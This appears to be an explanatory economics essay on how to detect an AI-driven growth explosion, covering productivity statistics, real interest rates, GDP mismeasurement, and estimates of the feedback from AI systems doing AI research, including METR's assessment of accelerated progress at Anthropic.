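The effect of using AI depends on how much people use it and how much it helps. According to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, 36% of people used it at the end of 2025, up from about 30% a year earlier, but only about 13% of working-age adults used it every day. Generative AI was involved in 5.7% of working hours in mid-2025, up from 4.1% in late 2024. If we assume it made people 25% more productive in those hours, output per hour across the economy would be about 1.4% higher than without AI. The increase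 in use since late 2024 would account for 0.4 percentage points of that. These figures are more than a year old, and both use and quality have probably risen since.

The information and communication industries provide some of the best evidence that AI is raising productivity. Their output rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. In Fortune (2026), Stephen Brown of the forecasting firm Capital Economics says that earlier job cuts probably reversed overhiring in the pandemic, but cuts have continued while the industries boomed. He concludes that AI is contributing a lot to productivity growth. But these industries also sell the computing and software that the AI boom requires, so strong demand for their products could produce the same figures. Rising output per hour in insurance, shipping or law, which use AI but do not build it, would be more convincing evidence.

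Energy use might also be a useful indicator, since more computing requires more electricity. The Stanford lab finds that electricity generation is growing slightly faster than its historical average, which it rates as mild evidence, while total energy use is growing at a normal rate. However, growth in electricity is a sign that more computers are being built, and it doesn't measure whether they are doing useful work.

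Wachter and Wachter treat the investment as a forecast. The companies risk bankruptcy if their profits don't grow along with their spending, so they must expect AI to become much more productive. In a model set up to match investment through 2027, each productivity boom raises productivity in the AI sector by a factor of about 2.7, and the chance of another boom is 50% a year for two years. This calculation shows what the companies would have to believe for their spending to make sense. It is weak evidence that they are right, because a bubble would produce the same investment figures.

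### What interest rates imply

Interest rates may give the earliest warning, because they depend on what people expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high.

Someone who expects to be ten times richer in twenty years has little reason to save, since an extra dollar matters more to them now than it will then. They would rather borrow and spend today. If most people think this way, interest rates must rise until enough people are willing to lend. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. High rates could therefore mean that investors expect either great wealth or extinction.

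A standard formula makes the first effect precise:

real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth

Impatience is how much people prefer to spend now simply because it is sooner, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1% and γ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives 31%.

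Investors are rarely certain, however, and this weakens the signal a lot. Let p be the chance that, by the time a bond is due, people will be either dead or so rich that the repayment hardly matters to them. The bond is then worth something to its owner only with probability 1 − p. For a bond with a single payment at the end, the extra yield needed to make up for this is

extra yield = −ln(1 − p) / years until repayment

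| Chance of explosion or extinction before repayment | Extra yield, 10-year bond (percentage points) | Extra yield, 30-year bond (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 16 | 5.4 |

If investors saw a 10% chance of a growth explosion within 30 years, the 30-year yield would rise by only about a third of a percentage point, which is well within its ordinary fluctuations. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect an explosion, but not that they consider it impossible.

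Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low. They concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within that time or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come. Someone who already thinks investors are ignoring AI can therefore accept the whole argument without changing their mind.

Real interest rates are somewhat elevated. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks the yield on 10-year inflation-protected US government bonds and rated it as mild evidence in July 2026. Another, undated edition of its tracker rates the yield as neutral. Both editions include the comment that rates are not decisively outside their historical range, so the yield is probably close to the line between the two categories. For comparison, a 25% chance of a growth explosion or extinction within ten years should add nearly three percentage points to this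 yield.

Interest rates can rise for reasons other than expected growth. Governments may borrow more, central banks may tighten policy, or technology firms may compete for funds to build data centres. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) adds that households might compete for wealth before transformative AI arrives. Lenders would then want higher interest even if they did not expect to become richer.

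Faster growth might also not raise interest rates at all. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, in which investors differ from one another. In the model, AI raises growth from 2% to 11%, but the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero and the extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6% to over 20%. The fall in rates is somewhat plausible, because people who fear losing their wages to machines have a strong reason to save and may want safe bonds even at very low rates. If Maresca is right, the gap between returns on shares and bonds could be more informative than bond yields.

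*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) objects that the effect of expected growth on saving depends on the kind of growth. People who expect only to own more of what they have now may see little point in saving. But if growth brings new goods they badly want, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, they might save more now to afford them later.

These objections make the interest-rate test less reliable, particularly as evidence against an explosion. A sharp rise in long-term real rates in many countries, without a matching rise in government borrowing, would still be worth taking seriously.

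### Lead times and false alarms

No economy has gone through an AI-driven explosion, so the lead times below come from the models and are rough.

| Indicator | Likely lead time before explosive growth | Commonest false alarm | Why it might stay normal during a real acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output growth | Very short if the change is sudden | Recovery from a recession | The automated sector is still small |
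| Productivity growth | Very short to a few years | Firms cutting idle hours | Official figures undervalue new products |
| Capital's share of income | Years to decades | Higher profits or rents | Workers doing the remaining tasks earn more |
| Elasticity of substitution | Possibly decades | Profits that look like a return on machines | Estimates describe older machines |
| Prices of capital goods | Years to decades | Cheaper imports | Demand for equipment pushes prices up |
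| Capital relative to output | Unclear | Output falling in a recession | The ratio can move either way |
| Information capital's share | Years | An investment boom, as around 2000 | Falling prices shrink its value |
| AI investment | One to several years | A bubble | Better software gets more from existing chips |
| Long-term real interest rates | Up to decades | Heavy government borrowing | Investors are wrong or want safe assets |

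Nordhaus concluded in 2017 that "the Singularity is not near", and the 2021 article keeps that conclusion. Of the six tests in the 2017 revision, three were negative, one was ambiguous, and two were positive, but even the positive ones implied a wait of about a century or more. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that four of the six predictions had the wrong sign in the version it discusses. These results are strong evidence that the American economy was not yet on the path in Nordhaus's model. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI systems that arrived later could put it on such a path, and his data end before those systems existed.

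Wages, which the forum summary includes, are a particularly uncertain test. In Nordhaus's simulation, wages eventually rise by 200% a year because there are so few workers relative to machines. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, wages stagnate while output explodes. So neither fast nor slow wage growth can rule out an explosion without an assumption about how workers and machines compete.

### What GDP leaves out

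If AI greatly increases what the economy produces, GDP may grow more slowly than production does, because GDP weights each product by how much people spend on it. When a product's price collapses, its weight can stay small however much of it people use.

Imagine an economy that spends $98 on ordinary goods and $2 on computing. Over 20 years, the amount of computing rises a thousandfold and its price falls to a thousandth of what it was, while nothing else changes, so people still spend $98 and $2. How much has the economy grown?

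| Prices used to compare the two years | Total growth over 20 years | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Prices at the start | 21-fold | 16% |
| Prices at the end | 2% | 0.1% |
| Prices updated continuously | 15% | 0.7% |

American statistics use a version of the last method. The 0.7% makes sense because consumers who spend 2% of their money on computing would give up only a little of everything else to get more of it, so a thousandfold increase doesn't make them a thousand times better off. But the example shows that computing can grow explosively for decades without a visible change in GDP growth. Jones shows that information technology has stayed below 5% of American value added since 1985. Growth in computing would show up more clearly in GDP if AI became a good substitute for labour, because spending would then shift towards AI.

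Free and new goods pose a different problem because GDP can miss their benefits. If an AI system gives free medical advice that someone would have paid $100 for, GDP may not rise, and if the advice replaces a paid appointment, GDP falls. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, argued that, for reasons like these, official figures were missing an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley.

Nordhaus agreed that statistics understate growth in some industries, and mobile phones are a clear example. But he argued that these errors distort measured total productivity only when they affect products that consumers buy. If statisticians undervalue the software a bank buys, the gain will show up in banking, because the bank will appear to produce more from the same inputs. So he looked for faster productivity growth outside information technology and found no broad acceleration up to 2014. The Stanford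 lab also wants to track unmeasured growth. It has no regularly updated figures for it but plans to add some from its GDP-B project.

The amount of growth statisticians could overlook is also limited. DeLong's rough adjustment for new goods added about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth. For official growth to be 3% while true growth was 30%, statisticians would have to miss new output worth more than a quarter of the economy every year. Undercounting could hide the early stages of an acceleration, or make growth of 5% look like 4%, but it is unlikely to hide an explosion for long.

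Revisions matter most when the changes being measured are small. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first estimated that American productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025. In the next quarter's release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised this to 5.2% because it had lowered its estimates of hours worked in every quarter from spring 2024 to autumn 2025, while its estimate of output stayed the same. Together with the new quarter's figures, this revision raised average growth for the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%.

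In Jones's baseline projection, AI raises annual income growth by only 0.3 points by 2040. An ordinary revision to working hours can cause a change of 0.2 points, which is nearly as large as the effect economists are trying to detect. The same change would be trivial if growth were 30%.

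## Looking for feedback in AI research itself

If AI transforms economic growth, it may speed up AI research first. AI development is too small a part of the economy for a change in its pace to show up quickly in GDP, but new models come out every few months and researchers can compare them on the same tests. Kremer looked for a feedback loop between people and ideas in estimates of ancient populations. A few companies may now have a similar loop, in which AI systems do some of the research that improves the next systems.

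### How strong the loop has to be

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how much a gain in AI capability adds to the next gain. We can call this the feedback strength. If it is 0.6, a gain of ten points on some capability scale lets the improved AI contribute six more, which lead to another 3.6, and so on. The table shows the gain in each round if the number of people and chips stays constant.

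| Round | Feedback strength 0.6 | Feedback strength 1 | Feedback strength 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 10 | 14 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 10 | 21 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 52 |
| Total after ten rounds | 25 | 100 | 260 |

If each round's gain is 0.6 times the previous one, the total never passes 25 points. If the ratio is above 1, each gain is larger than the last, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. Automating all AI research would not guarantee this acceleration, because the difficulty of finding improvements might grow faster than the automated researchers' abilities.

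Even a weak feedback loop can speed up progress, because AI companies keep adding people and chips. Suppose those additions alone would produce a gain of ten points per round. With feedback, the gain per round settles at 10/(1 − feedback strength), so a strength of 0.5 doubles it to 20 points. At that strength, progress would still fade if companies stopped adding people and chips.

### The September 2026 estimate

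Cunningham and colleagues estimate the feedback strength by multiplying three numbers:

feedback strength = return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability

Efficiency here means algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train an equally capable model. It has tripled every year, by one estimate. Research staff and the computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1. That is about three times the 0.32 used earlier for the whole economy.

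For the last number, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many AI benchmarks. The index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, or about 4.5 points each time compute doubles. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power.

They have almost no evidence for the middle number, so they work out how large it would have to be. With the other two at 1 and 6.5, the feedback strength passes 1 if each ECI point raises research effort by about 15%. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise the company's research productivity by about 15%.

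The actual effect seems smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear productivity gain for engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by spring 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives a feedback strength of 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be strengthening, since recent models help researchers much more than early ones did.

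They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they cite a survey of technical workers that found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. But estimates of algorithmic progress go up to tenfold a year. The table shows the feedback strength recalculated with these figures.

| Gain in research effort over 16 ECI points | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency rises tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
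| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 1.6 times | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The second row shows the overall effect of a fourfold gain in staff productivity if staff made up a third of research costs and the other inputs stayed the same. Only the most generous combination exceeds 1, and it probably overstates the return to research. It assumes that research effort triples each year, and the return is lower if effort has been growing faster than that. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

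The calculation also leaves out the money that better models bring in for more chips, so it may understate the total feedback.

Feedback can weaken, too, as AI uses up the easy improvements. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Training then needs 55% of the original computing power, so it becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that step needed no computing power at all, training would be only twice as efficient. In an experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Returns to spending on human researchers fell much more slowly.

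### Why one measurement isn't enough

Ord argues that a measured feedback strength above or below 1 is only limited evidence about whether an explosion will follow. The strength may change as AI improves, so he would also look at its trend and at how much companies can shorten each round of feedback.

Ord uses an old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If AIs doing research take two years to double computing speed, they then run twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if no round of improvement can take less than three months, computing speed ends up doubling every three months, or growing 16-fold a year. Ord expects AI development to follow a similar path, with a period of acceleration as machines replace slow human steps, then fast exponential growth, and eventually a plateau.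 He suggests requiring the leading companies to report how long their rounds of improvement take.

Whether AI progress appears to be accelerating can also depend on the measure of capability. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale, but Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, on which the same progress is exponential. Some measures could even reach infinity without much consequence. For example, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, a popular measure, would become infinite if a system were perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks in the test, even if it still learned new skills poorly.

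Ord also warns that AI research could become dangerously fast without any explosion. If AI sped up progress tenfold, companies would make a decade of progress every year. By the earlier formula, a feedback strength of 0.9 would be enough for this tenfold speedup.

### How much research AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development and that direct evidence has to come from inside AI companies. Anthropic has since begun to publish an index of how much of its own research AI does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated closely in more than 90% of the work, but it didn't work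 fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

Anthropic compiled these figures from Slack messages and other internal records, which outsiders can't check. It plans to publish the figures regularly, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

Even an accurate index of automation would be a poor measure of speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. If AI mostly did extra work that people would otherwise have skipped, research might hardly speed up at all.

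The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. An internal study published in October found that by August, employees' agents were running for six times as many hours as the employees worked. On some teams, reading everything these agents produced could take more than half the working week, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026).

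### Whether progress has sped up

The best evidence on the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and employs the lead author of the September paper, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models. It found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

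Anthropic's criterion for "dramatic acceleration" is a sustained doubling of the pace of progress that is attributable to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as thinking that Anthropic has already met it. On METR's central figures, it's a close call, because if the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. A year is also a short time for judging whether a change is sustained.

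The estimate is very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also warns that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Lorica reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. This last figure is especially relevant to the growth-explosion argument because a single company can speed up by catching up with its rivals.

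Unreleased models make the data more current, but they can distort the comparison unless researchers date every model the same way. Suppose capability rises by ten points a year and companies release models six months after training them. If researchers date old models by their release and the newest one by its training, the last year seems to contain 18 months of progress, and a constant pace looks like a 1.5-fold acceleration. Infobae reports that METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published for the Haiku 5.5 model because METR included newer, unreleased models.

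Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers.

If AI has made progress 1.8 times as fast and the pace has settled, the earlier formula gives a feedback strength of 0.44, close to the 0.56 implied by Anthropic's staff survey. But the pace may not have settled. With a feedback strength of 0.5, the pace rises to 1.5 times its original level after one round, then 1.75 and 1.88, and never passes 2. With a strength of 1.2, it rises to 2.2, then 3.6 and 5.4. A doubling could therefore come from several rounds of weak feedback or about one round of strong feedback. Another year of measurements should help distinguish the two, if researchers also track the growth of staff and computing power.

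Staff surveys might detect a recent strengthening sooner. The Indian Express reports that, in informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken literally, the polls imply that research effort doubled, which would meet the 15% threshold if the newer model scored less than 4.5 ECI points higher than Mythos 5. But METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and faster individuals don't necessarily make the whole company faster. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size and framing.

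### From faster research to GDP

AI research could speed up greatly while the economy grows at its usual rate. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. The research loop needs only the narrow ones. AI might improve very quickly at programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and much more slowly at managing a hospital or repairing a roof. Large advances in a few kinds of work would then add little to total output because of weak links.

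The need to run experiments could also slow the loop before it affects the economy. By one estimate, about 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. If AI produces ten times as many ideas but the number of chips stays the same, researchers can test each idea with only a tenth as much computing power. More chips require factories, electricity and data centres, and local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

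Businesses also have to put AI to use. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year.

The table sets out what would support or break each link between AI research and explosive growth.

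| Link | Result that would support it | Result that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI makes research more productive | Teams randomly given a newer model complete more successful research | They produce more code but no more successful research |
| More research effort improves algorithms | Efficiency keeps rising in step with effort | Extra effort brings ever smaller gains, as in the small-model experiment |
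| Better algorithms make AI more capable | Capability rises even when training compute stays fixed | Gains disappear unless training compute also grows |
| Each gain leads to a larger one | Progress keeps accelerating without faster growth in staff or chips | The pace settles at a new, higher level |
| Narrow gains spread to other work | AI improves as quickly at tasks whose results are hard to check | Progress stays confined to programming, mathematics and similar fields |
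| Broad ability raises output | Firms in many industries produce much more with the same workers | Tasks AI can't do, scarce equipment or slow adoption hold output back |

AI can raise growth even if the fourth link fails, since weak feedback can still speed up research while companies add people and chips. The last two links are essential, and no measure of research speed can test them.

AI companies could test the earlier links much better than outsiders can. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to publish their spending on running AI systems that do research, because almost no such data exist.
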